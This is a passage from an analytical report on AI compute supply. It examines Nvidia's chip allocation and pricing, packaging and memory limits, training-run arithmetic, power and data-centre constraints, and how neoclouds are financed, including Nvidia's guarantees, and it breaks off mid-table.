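The chips usually reach buyers through a server maker. Contract manufacturers build racks for large buyers such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle, while smaller customers buy from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, often through a reseller. A small buyer may therefore wait for Nvidia to supply the server maker and then for the server maker to get to its order. Martin reported that the whole wait can last up to a year. By contrast, hyperscalers brought Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, according to Kerravala.

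### How much discretion Nvidia has

Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly Nvidia keeps to its queue. Huang said in February 2024 that the company does its best to "allocate fairly" (Fortune, 2024). He also told Patel that a story about Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk begging him for chips over dinner was false. He said the dinner took place, but they only had to place an order.

Other evidence suggests that Huang had more discretion than a strict queue would allow. According to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, he has always closely tracked how many chips each cloud company gets, which he would have little need to do if orders were simply filled in sequence. People who attended a meeting in Berlin in October recall that he complained to neocloud executives that they were charging too little and added, "I could just give all this capacity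 to Elon!" An irritable remark is not a policy, but the threat would have been empty if order dates alone determined who got chips.

Huang also told Patel that Nvidia does not pick winners, although he said in the same interview that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. Nvidia has a commercial reason to help neoclouds, since the largest hyperscalers design their own accelerators and could one day buy far fewer of Nvidia's. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products, while sales to everyone else rose 195 percent from a year earlier to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The reported growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share fell from about 69 percent to 56 percent over that year.

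That shift could mean that Nvidia favoured neoclouds, but there are other possible explanations. Hyperscalers may have ordered less because they had chips of their own, and some AI labs had begun to build data centres and buy chips for themselves. Nvidia's policy also doesn't seem to depend on Huang alone. He resigned on 12 November and had returned by the end of the month. In between, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, led the earnings call at which the company described uniform prices and priority for ready sites.

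A queue favours early buyers over newer companies, even when it is run fairly. According to an analysis by the rental company Thunder Compute, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon placed orders worth billions of dollars for Blackwell chips in 2025, which committed most of Nvidia's output through 2026 and into 2027. The readiness rule is also hard for a new company to meet, because Nvidia wants to see the company's building before it sends chips, but lenders want to know that the company will get chips before they finance the building.

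### Why a seller might ration

A company that cannot meet demand normally raises its price until some customers drop out. In August, customers wanted about $200 of Nvidia products for every $170 that suppliers could support. If doubling the price would halve the quantity demanded, an increase of about 18 percent would have closed the gap. If buyers were only half as sensitive to price, Nvidia would have needed an increase of about 38 percent. On expected revenue of roughly $700 billion, even the smaller increase would have been worth more than $120 billion a year, though the true figure would be lower if demand forecasts were inflated.

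Huang argues that changing prices with demand is bad business practice. He wants customers to be able to rely on a quoted price, even "if demand goes through the roof". South (2026), in *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder*, interprets this as giving up short-term pricing power to keep customers in the long term. That trade is plausible for a company whose customers plan data centres years ahead and write software for its chips. If customers expected the company to raise prices in every shortage, they would have good reason to write software that also runs on other hardware.

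Competition strengthens the case for Nvidia to restrain its prices. Patel suggested to Huang that a rival's chip could be considerably worse than Nvidia's and still save a buyer money, because Nvidia's margins are so high. Huang replied that Nvidia keeps about 70 percent of its revenue after production costs, and that the partners who help companies make their own chips keep about 65 percent. "What are you really saving?" he asked. On his figures, a buyer would save about 14 percent. A chip that costs $10,000 to make would sell for $33,300 at Nvidia's margin and $28,600 at the partner's. If Nvidia raised its price by 18 percent, the saving would grow to 27 percent, and more customers would find it worthwhile to design their own chips.

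Another reason may be that a dominant company invites attention from competition authorities if it raises prices steeply in a shortage. This motive is harder to document than the others, and Huang's stated reasons would be enough without it.

Rationing also has two benefits for Nvidia that don't show up in its quarterly revenue. It gives the company influence, because customers who get chips for less than they are worth could lose that discount by offending Nvidia, while buyers who paid full value at auction would have no discount to lose. It also lets Nvidia spread chips among many customers, whereas an auction might leave most of the chips with the three or four richest.

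### Who gets the gain

When Nvidia charges less than a chip is worth, the buyer gains the difference. A company that rents out its accelerators can collect that gain through higher rents. At the November earnings call, Kress said that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60 percent since its launch. If the rent rises from $5 an hour to $8 and the chip is rented 80 percent of the time, its owner earns about $21,000 more a year.

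Chip owners may not gain from rising rental prices either. If a neocloud has rented out its chips for several years at a fixed price, the gain goes to its tenant, which may be what annoyed Huang in Berlin. Kress said that some customers renewing contracts for the older Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price, so before renewing they had been paying as little as half the going rate.

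Because a place in the queue is valuable, companies will spend money to get one. They order earlier than they need to, put up buildings before they are sure of getting chips, and court Nvidia's chief executive. Some of that spending is wasteful for society. An auction would avoid the waste by giving Nvidia the full value of a place in the queue, but smaller customers would not consider that an improvement.

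Rationed chips can still reach the right users if the first buyer can rent them out. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI lab, built very large data centres and now rents part of them to Anthropic and Google. In such cases, the first allocation affects who makes money from the chips and who has to rent them from a competitor more than it affects which models eventually run on them.

### Was the shortage artificial?

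This account assumes that Nvidia's price is too low to balance supply and demand. Reports from November 2026 cast some doubt on that. According to these reports, Huang had told his finance team, apparently around August, that large cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory than it needed. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, adds that the hardware had become too expensive even for some of the largest customers, and repeats speculation that Nvidia created the appearance of a shortage to justify high prices.

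A company that holds back output to raise its price does not usually have a queue, because anyone willing to pay the high price can buy at once. Waits of up to a year and rising rents suggest that Nvidia is not doing this. Nvidia also reportedly responded to the surplus by financing smaller customers who would take the chips, which would make little sense if it wanted to keep them scarce. By late October it had increased its orders from suppliers again. Its own researchers were short of chips too. Bryan Catanzaro, who works on Nvidia's Nemotron models, told Fortune (2026) in April that limited access to GPUs was pushing his team to make the models more efficient.

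The reports suggest that Nvidia is closer to the highest price it could charge than the rental market implies. If hyperscalers are already leaving because of the cost, a further 18 percent increase might drive away many more of them than the simple calculation allows for. Neoclouds and labs without chips of their own would probably stay, so Nvidia may be charging them too little while charging hyperscalers about as much as they will pay.

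### Higher prices for 2027 systems

Huang's promise covers prices Nvidia has already quoted, but the company can still quote higher prices for later deliveries. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026), written for the computing marketplace Akash, compares two August reports on price increases for Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin servers shipping from early 2027. Bloomberg put the increase at more than 15 percent, and The Information put it at about 17 percent. An increase of 17 percent would add at least $5 billion to the hardware cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

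Both reports attribute the increase to the cost of memory, and the numbers are consistent with that. Morgan Stanley estimated in May that a current GB300 rack cost $3.99 million, including $374,000 of memory. Doubling the price of memory would raise the cost of the rack by 9 percent, and tripling it would raise the cost by 19 percent. Memory could therefore account for between half and all of the increase. Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 percent in the October quarter to 72 to 73 percent in its next fiscal year. If it were raising prices to take advantage of a shortage, it should expect its margin to rise.

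Morgan Stanley estimates that the newer Vera Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million. It holds 72 accelerators, as the older rack does, so the cost per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the rack, rises from about $55,000 to $108,000. Memory accounts for 43 percent of the difference. Computing power may still get cheaper, because a Rubin chip does more work than its predecessor, but a buyer needs almost twice as much money for a single rack.

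### The way around Nvidia

Google and Amazon can avoid Nvidia's queue because they have their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium. They use some of these chips themselves and rent others to customers, the most important of which is Anthropic. Anthropic announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs days before Huang's interview with Patel, and it planned to buy many TPUs outright in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

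Anthropic got access to these chips partly through its investors. Google and Amazon invested large sums in it early on, and in return it used their computing power. Huang told Patel that Nvidia could not make such investments then, and that he had wrongly assumed venture capitalists would pay for the labs' computing. Nvidia has since reportedly invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. For a lab without chips, selling shares to a company that has them can be as important as a place in Nvidia's queue, though the lab has to look likely to succeed.

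Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs, and Google trains its own Gemini models on them. These facts were already hard to reconcile with Huang's claim in April that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend" and that without it neither TPUs nor Trainium would be growing. A few months later, Huang himself was reportedly warning his finance team that large cloud companies would use other chips.

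In-house chips add much less to the world's total computing power, because they need the same memory and packaging as Nvidia's. Bajarin (2026) estimates in *Masters of the Supply Chain* that Nvidia secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, roughly half of TSMC's packaging output, and was taking most of the extra capacity as TSMC added it. Everyone else had to compete for the rest. He argues that large buyers win this competition because they committed money before the shortage began, and that smaller chip designers can no longer count on their launch dates.

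If TSMC moved 10,000 of Nvidia's packaging wafers to Google, Google could make about 144,000 more large accelerators, assuming 16 packages per wafer and a 90 percent success rate. Nvidia would make about 144,000 fewer if its packages were the same size. Total compute would then change only by the difference in how much work the two designs do per wafer. If Nvidia had no use for the wafers, total compute would rise by the full output of Google's extra chips, so the reported surplus matters here too. Over several years, orders from Google and Amazon also give TSMC and the memory makers more reason to expand, which benefits Nvidia's customers too.

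### Who owns the world's AI compute, and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

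These shares are rough estimates. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not publish what each one buys. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result based on their capital spending. An error could easily shift several percentage points from one hyperscaler to another, but only a much larger error would change the finding that five companies own most of the compute.

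Owners often rent their chips to others, so ranking the companies that train the largest models by chips used gives a different order from ranking them by chips owned. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading labs were using for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Lab | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main source |
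|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta's own fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's own data centres |

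OpenAI, perhaps the world's largest user of AI computing power, owned very little of what it used. Its figure is the best supported because OpenAI has published the electrical power of its fleet, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they split their chips between the lab, cloud customers and other products.

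The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that this was probably less than half of the world's total, and that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent of that total. The remaining chips ran other companies' models, recommendation systems, scientific work and other cloud workloads. A lab can therefore grow faster than the world's chip supply for some years by outbidding these other users. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending.

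### The arithmetic of a large training run

How many chips does it take to train a large model? One can estimate the number with a short formula:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training)

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4 and twice as much as Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025. These comparisons rely on outside estimates of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. The leading labs rarely publish such figures, and one of them may well have passed 10^27 by late 2026.

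An Nvidia B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips in a large cluster fall short of that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If they achieve 40 percent of it, one B200 performs about 7.8 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and the run needs about 129,000 of them.

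The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. At 30 percent of peak speed, the run would need 171,000 chips. It would need 64,000 if the developer could either use 8-bit arithmetic throughout, which doubles the B200's speed, or let the run last 200 days. The largest cluster of 2024, xAI's, had 100,000 of the older H100s. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had brought them online in three months. That cluster would have needed about 290 days to complete the run.

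Nvidia does not publish how many chips it sells, but its revenue and rack prices allow a rough estimate. Its data-centre revenue in the October quarter was $107.6 billion, including about $20 billion from Vera Rubin. Dividing that $20 billion by $7.8 million a rack and the rest by $3.99 million gives about 24,500 racks, or 1.8 million accelerators. This is too high because some of the revenue came from networking and other products sold separately, but too low because Nvidia does not receive the whole price of a rack. Bajarin's packaging estimate gives a similar figure. At 16 packages a wafer and a 90 percent success rate, 650,000 wafers would yield 9.4 million large accelerators a year, or 2.3 million a quarter.

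On the lower figure, 129,000 chips are about 7 percent of one quarter's output, or roughly what Nvidia sells in a week. Even if actual output were half that estimate, Nvidia would sell that many in only two weeks.

The run would also fit within the fleet of any lab in the table. Its 129,000 chips are equivalent to about 290,000 H100s, a sixth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 and nearly half of what SpaceXAI was using. These labs could not devote all their chips to one run, because they also need them to serve users and run experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer would need chips for experiments too, so 129,000 is a minimum.

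### What keeps a newcomer out

A quarter of Nvidia's output could supply about 14 runs of this size, so total chip supply does not prevent a fifteenth company from training. A newcomer with a building for the chips could train its model if Nvidia set aside one week's production for it. If Nvidia instead doubled its output but kept the same queue, companies that had already ordered would get the additional chips first, and a newcomer without an order would benefit only indirectly, from shorter waits and lower chip rental prices.

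Few buyers get enough of Nvidia's chips for the training run. If Nvidia divided the 1.8 million accelerators as it did in the October quarter, hyperscalers would get about a million, and everyone else, including neoclouds, governments and ordinary businesses, would get 800,000. If 50 of these other customers shared the 800,000 equally, each would get 16,000, an eighth of what the run requires. To do the run, one of them would have to collect two years' worth of deliveries or rent from several of the others.

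Money is the other obstacle. At about $55,000 per accelerator, racks for the run would cost roughly $7 billion, not counting the building and electricity. Renting would be cheaper for a single run. The run uses 309 million GPU-hours, which would cost $1.9 billion at $6.22 an hour, the median on-demand price Narahari gives for a B200 in August. That figure is only a rough guide, because far fewer than the required 129,000 chips are available to rent by the hour at that price. A handful of start-ups can raise $2 billion, but almost every other would-be developer could not afford the run, however short Nvidia's queue was.

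Total production matters much more for larger runs.

| Size of run | B200s for 100 days | Compared with Nvidia's quarterly output | Cost at $6.22 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,900 | less than 1 percent | $0.2 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 129,000 | 7 percent | $1.9 billion |
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.29 million | 73 percent | $19 billion |
| 10^29 FLOP | 12.9 million | seven times as much | $190 billion |

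A full quarter's chip output would equip one company to train at 10^28 FLOP, but not two. Changing the order in which buyers receive chips could not then let a dozen companies train at that scale in the same year, and an additional competitor would have to wait for more factories or better chips. Chips are improving, so the size of training run that uses up a quarter's output will rise. But OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the largest runs grow at close to that rate, a frontier run that would have needed one week of Nvidia's production in 2026 will need most of a quarter's within two years.

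## Electricity, data centres and credit as rival limits

A training run of 10^28 FLOP would need 1.29 million accelerators, most of a quarter's supply. They would draw about 2.7 gigawatts, nearly twice what the neocloud CoreWeave had running in all its data centres in mid-2026. Few companies could borrow enough to buy that many chips. If electricity or credit runs out before chips do, making more chips will not add to the world's computing power.

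### From megawatts to chips

*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a rental market study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. That is 2.1 kilowatts per chip, or roughly 480,000 chips per gigawatt. The chip itself uses less, because the cluster also contains network equipment, storage and ordinary processors. Data centre capacity figures usually leave out cooling, which might add a fifth to what the site draws from the grid.

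Nvidia's sales in the October quarter were equivalent to roughly 1.8 million accelerators, which would need 3.8 gigawatts. A year of sales at that rate would need 15 gigawatts. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* puts revenue per gigawatt at about $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. This is presumably Nvidia's own revenue, since $25 billion divided by the 480,000 chips in a gigawatt is $52,000 each, close to the price of a Blackwell chip with its share of the rack. As a rough check, these figures imply that the quarter's sales would need about 4 gigawatts.

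The same survey cites a second-hand figure of 307 gigawatts for US data-centre projects under negotiation, equal to about 15 years of construction at the 2025 rate. That implies builders were adding about 20 gigawatts a year in the United States alone. But other hardware needs this capacity too. Nvidia uses only about half of TSMC's packaging, so other companies' accelerators may need nearly as much electricity as Nvidia's, and ordinary servers also need space. The totals for demand and construction are too close, and too rough, to show which input will run out first.

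### How a data centre gets its electricity

A developer who wants grid power applies to the local utility or grid operator, which studies whether existing lines and power stations can handle the extra load. If they can't, someone has to build new lines or a substation before the site can open. The site also needs transformers, which reduce the grid's high voltage to a level the equipment can use. Eaton, a large maker of electrical equipment, had roughly twice as many unfilled orders in mid-2026 as a year earlier.

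The survey puts the median time from connection request to operation at 61 months, but doesn't specify whether this covers data centres, power stations or both. With a wait of about five years, projects that applied in 2021 are connecting now, but a company that discovers in 2026 that it needs another gigawatt probably can't get it from the grid before 2031.

Some grids are also short of power stations, and a new substation doesn't help if there is no spare generation to supply it. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, holds auctions in which it pays generators to be available in a future year. According to the survey, one of these auctions reached its price ceiling and still fell 6,623 megawatts short.

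Developers can avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, usually from gas. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) argues that this makes power supply more flexible than chip supply, because a developer can choose between large gas plants and banks of smaller engines, while only a few factories can make accelerators. It points out that Cummins makes about a million diesel engines a year, although most go into vehicles. Large gas turbines are no longer easy to get. GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts under contract in July 2026 and was mostly sold out through 2030. Only about a fifth of that capacity was for data centres, enough to power roughly 18 months of Nvidia's chip output.

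AI companies could get more turbines by outbidding other customers, much as chip designers can outbid phone makers for logic wafers. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one GB300 costs about $1,500 a year. A B200 rented 80 percent of the time at August's median on-demand price brings in about $44,000 a year. Its owner could pay triple the normal rate for electricity and still make money, so expensive power will stop very few AI data centres, and delays are a much greater obstacle.

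Buildings are also cheap compared with the equipment inside them. TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner that now leases out powered buildings, spends $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, or $17,000 to $21,000 per chip. An accelerator with its share of the rack costs about $55,000 and ages much faster than a building. A sensible company would therefore rather let a building stand empty than leave chips idle.

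To have the building ready, developers must order equipment with long delivery times, such as turbines, before they have a tenant. In 2026, The Information described a new kind of contract for this, the cost reimbursement agreement, in which the prospective tenant asks the developer to start buying and promises to cover the cost if the lease falls through. Lenders accept that promise as protection for a loan, and they or the tenant may be able to take over the turbines and resell them.

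### Chips without a socket

In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Three months later Altman called chips the bottleneck. In July 2026 Musk said that Tesla "simply won't have enough AI chips" unless it solved memory, logic and packaging. Altman and Musk buy chips, so they have less reason than Nvidia to exaggerate a shortage.

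No company publishes how many accelerators it has received but not installed, but one can estimate how many would be normal. According to Kerravala, hyperscalers took about a month to bring Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems into production, about half as long as they needed for Grace Blackwell. If Nvidia delivers 600,000 chips a month and each takes a month to install, 600,000 are uninstalled at any time, or 1.2 million if installation takes two months. A report of half a million uninstalled chips would therefore be poor evidence of a power shortage, whereas a backlog that grew faster than sales every quarter would be much better evidence.

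The indirect signs in 2026 were mixed. Supermicro's chief executive said in August that revenue was low partly because shortages of power, cooling and networking had delayed customers. But Oracle reported that 97.5 percent of its GPUs were in use, and an executive of IREN, a neocloud, said that the market had no idle GPUs. Utilisation rates normally count only installed chips, however, so chips still in storage would not lower them.

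Another possible sign of idle chips is that the money customers owed Nvidia rose 55 percent in the quarter to July, while its revenue rose about 18 percent. Customers with nowhere to install their chips might pay late, but so would customers who received most of their chips near the end of the quarter or who had longer credit terms. None of this evidence establishes that there is a hidden stockpile, but it doesn't rule one out, because a company with idle chips has good reason not to disclose them.

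### When electricity might become the limit

Altman expected energy to become the main limit by 2027, according to TBPN Digest, and *AI infrastructure supply and demand* gives the same date. TeraWulf's chief executive also expects access to power to become the defining constraint, but his company earns money by leasing out sites that have it. Nvidia, which sells chips, expects chip supply to limit its sales until January 2028.

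The move to Vera Rubin makes 2027 look early for the world as a whole. A gigawatt supports $40 billion of Rubin systems, compared with $25 billion of Blackwell systems, so each dollar of Rubin sales needs about five-eighths as much electricity. If Nvidia sold only Blackwell systems this year and only Rubin systems next year, revenue growth of 75 percent would raise the power needed for a year's output by 9 percent. If half of next year's sales were still Blackwell, the increase would be 42 percent. Nvidia's planned price increases would lower both figures.

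Builders still have to find that much new power every year, unless owners free up power by switching off old chips. Builders could fall behind even if chip output grew slowly. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期*, a Chinese market report from 中财网 dated 4 December 2026, reported investors' worry that chip supply would exceed what data centres could install.

Data-centre buildings were already scarce in mid-2026, when chips were thought to be the main limit. About 1 percent of data-centre space in North America was vacant. The landlord Digital Realty raised rents on renewed leases by 25.4 percent in the second quarter, compared with 5.0 percent in the first. The simple formula gives a positive shadow price only to the scarcest input, but companies were paying more for both chips and buildings.

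One explanation is that companies were renting space for later years. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion, and Meta's were $279 billion. Neither company would have leased so much space unless it expected to get chips to fill it. Another explanation is that some companies were short of space while others were short of chips, so the price of each went up.

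### Borrowing against chips

A gigawatt of Blackwell chips and the buildings to house them costs roughly $35 billion. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb says a $30 billion financing package for a single data centre would have been unprecedented five years ago. The firm cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that the industry will need just over $900 billion of financing in 2028. By comparison, all the companies in the S&P 500 together spent about $950 billion on capital investment in 2024.

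Hyperscalers can pay for much of this from profits and borrow the rest cheaply. A neocloud has far less money, so it borrows against the chips and the rent they will earn. It usually starts by signing an offtake contract, in which a customer agrees to rent a whole cluster for four or five years. The neocloud puts the chips and the contract into a separate company, whose only business is that cluster. A lender pays part of the purchase price, the customer's rent repays the loan, and the neocloud keeps what is left. If the rent stops, the lender can take the chips without competing with the neocloud's other creditors.

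The advance rate is the share of the chips' value that the lender will lend. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in August 2023 at a reported advance rate of about 70 percent, which implies more than $3 billion of H100 servers, according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral*. The remaining 30 percent protects the lender if the chips lose value faster than the borrower repays.

Peony's *Neocloud Capital Raise (2026)* (2026), a vendor's guide to such deals, describes the loan as a race between repayment and the fall in the chips' value. A high advance rate gives the borrower more debt to repay, while a rule that spare cash goes to the lender speeds up repayment. The customer's contract should outlast the loan. Similarly, Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026) notes that the equipment's useful life, the contract and the debt can all end on different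 dates. If a three-year contract supports a five-year loan, repayment in the last two years depends on what three-year-old chips will rent for.

### What a lower advance rate does

A hypothetical neocloud wants to fill a 50-megawatt site with 24,000 GB300s at $55,000 each, including their share of the racks. It already has the building and $264 million in cash. The table compares a lender that advances 80 percent of the purchase price with one that advances 50 percent.

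| | 80 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 24,000 chips | $1,320 million | $1,320 million |
| Loan | $1,056 million | $660 million |
| Cash the neocloud must find | $264 million | $660 million |
| Cash per chip | $11,000 | $27,500 |
| Chips it can buy with $264 million | 24,000 | 9,600 |

The lender's cut raises the cash needed per chip by two and a half times, and the neocloud can buy 60 percent fewer chips. In general:

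chips a borrower can buy = cash ÷ (price per chip × (1 − advance rate))

A higher interest rate does much less damage than a smaller loan. Suppose the neocloud keeps the 80 percent loan and repays it in equal yearly amounts over five years, but the rate rises from 6.25 to 9.5 percent. Its payments go up by about $23 million a year, or $940 per chip. Rent from the chips can probably cover that. The neocloud would find it much harder to raise an extra $16,500 per chip before any customer has paid rent.

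The customer can fill the gap by paying upfront. IREN has a five-year contract with Microsoft worth $9.7 billion for 200 megawatts, with 20 percent paid upfront. On the same terms, a 50-megawatt contract would be worth about $2.4 billion, with $485 million paid upfront. With that payment and its own $264 million, the neocloud in the example could buy all 24,000 chips even at a 50 percent advance rate. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that smaller labs were agreeing to pay more than 20 percent upfront on long contracts.

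Lenders therefore look closely at who is renting the chips. Data Gravity reports that CoreWeave can borrow at 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate if the customer is a hyperscaler, but pays 4.5 to 5.5 points above it if the customer is weaker, for broadly the same hardware. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* treats a rise from 2.25 to 5.50 points in five months as a sign that CoreWeave's credit was getting worse. But if the later loan was backed by a weaker customer, that may explain most of the rise, and lenders may have been no more worried about CoreWeave than before.

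Tenants' credit also affects what they pay for electricity and buildings. Anthropic, which has no credit rating, pays TeraWulf about $2.37 million a year per megawatt, while Amazon pays about $1.22 million per megawatt for other space. The leases may not be identical, but if Amazon could rent Anthropic's 401 megawatts at the price Amazon pays now and sublet them at Anthropic's price, it would make about $460 million a year from its better credit. SemiAnalysis describes hyperscalers doing much the same with neoclouds. A hyperscaler signs the offtake contract, the neocloud uses that contract to borrow at a lower rate, and the hyperscaler rents the chips to a lab for a share of the revenue.

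Credit is the first limit for operators without such customers. According to gasteizresearch's *Financing Small AI Data Centers*, large lenders will fund capacity only for hyperscalers and frontier labs. A company that wants to rent out chips by the hour has no five-year contract to show a bank, so it may be unable to buy chips even though they would be rented almost all the time.

By mid-year, SemiAnalysis (2026) considered financing one of the biggest obstacles to building large clusters for general use. Neoclouds had $45 billion to $50 billion of cash and available credit but had contracted to build $165 billion to $175 billion of capacity. Only 21 percent of that capacity was running. CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power but was using 1.5. It aimed to have 1.7 gigawatts active by the end of the year, according to I/O Fund, an investment research company.

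A memory shortage caused some of this shortage of money. In early 2026, server makers raised AI server prices by much more than their own costs had risen, and SemiAnalysis reports that some operators delayed or abandoned clusters because the expected returns had become too low.

When the lender in the example cuts back, it leaves 14,400 chips that a hyperscaler with cash can buy instead, so the world's total is likely to fall only if lenders pull back from many buyers at once. The unsold servers reported in November could be a sign that this was happening, but new export rules arrived the same month and could also explain them.

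### Nvidia as guarantor

Nvidia (2026) acknowledged in its August filing with US securities regulators that neoclouds and AI labs could not raise as much financing as companies with investment-grade credit ratings, and that this could reduce its own growth. A company has little reason to tell its shareholders this unless it is true. Nvidia has responded by backing its customers with its own credit.

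| Nvidia's support, summer 2026 | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for an OpenAI site in Ohio | up to $105 billion | If OpenAI defaults on its leases |
| Guarantees for neoclouds' data-centre leases | up to $3.5 billion | If a neocloud defaults |
| Promises to rent capacity from neoclouds | $36 billion | If others do not use the capacity |
| Data-centre leases meant for other companies | $20 billion | Unless it can pass the leases on |
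| Shareholdings | $99 billion, plus $25 billion promised | At the time of investment |

These amounts should not be added together, because Nvidia has already spent some of the money and may never have to pay the rest. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reported that Nvidia's guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion, to $118 billion, by November. The $118 billion is the most Nvidia could lose on the guarantees if its partners defaulted.

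Nearly all of the guaranteed amount is for one campus in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy is building data centres with 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI to lease for 20 years. The guarantees take effect in nine phases, starting in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, and end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. They cover only part of the rent and electricity. Spread over 20 years, $105 billion is about $1.24 million per megawatt a year, almost the same as Amazon's rent.

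In return, the campus will use Nvidia hardware almost exclusively. At $40 billion per gigawatt, equipping it once would bring Nvidia about $170 billion. Nvidia would benefit from that exchange if OpenAI paid its rent. Kress has called Nvidia's investments in partners low-risk, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Nvidia also reached outline agreements with financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and KKR, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors.

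Nvidia guarantees a neocloud a minimum revenue, typically for six years, by agreeing to rent its capacity and pay for it whether or not Nvidia uses it. The neocloud can borrow against that commitment to buy the chips, then look for customers who will pay more. If it finds them, Nvidia's obligation shrinks, and under some agreements Nvidia takes a share of the revenue above the minimum.

### Does the finance create the demand?

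Critics call this kind of finance circular. A lender approves a loan because Nvidia has promised to rent the chips, the neocloud spends the loan on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the sale. Analysts then cite Nvidia's sales as proof that customers want more computing power. But if the buyer could borrow only because the seller promised to rent the chips, the purchase is weak evidence that anyone else wants them. I/O Fund lists such deals among the red flags of the neocloud boom.

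The $118 billion is weaker support for this objection than it seems. 中财网 presents the guarantees as a way of keeping sales going, but the Ohio campus won't open its first phase until fiscal 2029, so guarantees for it can't have paid for chips in 2026. The $36 billion of rental promises is more relevant. IREN's contract with Microsoft works out at about $20,000 per chip a year. At that rate, $36 billion would rent about 300,000 chips, roughly two weeks of Nvidia's production, for six years. Lower guaranteed rents would support more chips, but still few compared with annual sales. Hyperscalers, which buy over half of Nvidia's data-centre products, don't need its guarantees to borrow.

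Nvidia's shareholdings are a bigger concern, because the labs it invests in can spend the money on computing power. But the investment creates lasting demand only if the labs' customers keep paying. If a lab spends Nvidia's money on chips and can't sell the output, Nvidia has in effect bought its own chips. A lab that sells the output at a profit was short of credit, and Nvidia was right to supply it.

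Nvidia's rental promises will be a fairly good test of the critics' argument. If neoclouds find other tenants, Nvidia's commitments will fall without its having to use the capacity, but if Nvidia ends up as the main tenant, the critics were right about those chips.

The effect of finance also depends on whether chips are scarce. When Nvidia could sell every chip it made, financial support for a neocloud mainly took chips away from another buyer. Once some chips are unsold, the same support puts more chips to use and raises total compute, at least for as long as someone pays for the electricity.

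The guarantees could also fail just when they are needed. Data Gravity warns that customers, lenders and guarantors all depend on continued demand for AI, even though they look like separate sources of protection. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, so two such quarters would cover all $118 billion. But Nvidia would probably earn less if OpenAI and several neoclouds were defaulting together.

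### Short of power here, short of chips there

In July 2026 Alphabet's chief executive said that Google was "supply constrained", and Google was renting data-centre capacity from other companies as a stopgap. Tesla expected to run out of chips. Supermicro's customers were waiting for power, and many neoclouds were short of money. These accounts can all be true, because the input that limits computing power differs from one company to another.

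A company with more chips than it can power can trade with one that has spare power.

| | Chips owned | Chips it can power | Running before trade | Running after trade |
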